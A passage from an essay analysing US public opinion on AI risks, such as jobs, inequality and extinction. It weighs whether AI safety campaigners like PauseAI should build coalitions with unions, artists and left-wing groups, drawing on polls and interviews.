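| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

A third of adults is about 89 million people, so the fear of extinction is not limited to a small group. But nearly twice as many saw a high risk to jobs, and about two-thirds opposed building new data centres. A 2025 Seismic poll, which Transformer cites, found that extinction ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. The PauseAI volunteer estimated that a quarter to a half of the people he met while handing out leaflets were open to the argument about extinction. Most of the others did not dispute it, but paid much more attention when he talked about unemployment, military uses or deepfakes.

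Much of the organising is also about other issues. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (June 2026) described artists and activists organising over copyright, jobs and creative control. The reasons Denver7 reported for the Colorado walkouts did not include extinction.

If this is the main demand, the quiet norm can't have suppressed much of it. An illustrator angry about the use of her pictures did not need permission or encouragement from AI safety researchers to protest, and she would have had little reason to join them. Unions and artists' groups could have asked people like her to act, and had more reason to do so once the products existed. The growth of these protests would then be weak evidence about whether AI safety advocates should have spoken up sooner about extinction.

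Alex McCoy, who works on building a left-wing coalition at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that conversations about extinction among rich technology workers would not bring hundreds of people to a protest. He thinks jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will, and that these issues are all symptoms of a few unaccountable investors and executives having too much power. John Sherman, the podcast host, agrees, though his own main concern is extinction. He wants campaigners to start with whatever already worries a family about AI.

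The commentator Anton Leicht fears that such a coalition would drop the risk of extinction when writing a law. He thinks the AI safety community's main assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could lose both. Research on other movements gives him some support. Klandermans warns that when campaigners borrow an organisation's network, the organisation may use the campaign for its own ends. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that groups that stay out will have no influence on the result. He is probably right, but groups that take part are not guaranteed influence either.

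One popular demand, that the government keep AI under human control, comes closer to PauseAI's. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that eight in ten Americans wanted their government to prioritise this, about as many as wanted it to protect workers. Campaigners could build on this without first persuading anyone that extinction is likely. But people can want human control without wanting a pause. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI altogether, and that most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Someone who holds both views might support a treaty that slows both countries, which is what PauseAI proposes. Until China agrees to one, they may well vote for a politician who promises to stay ahead.
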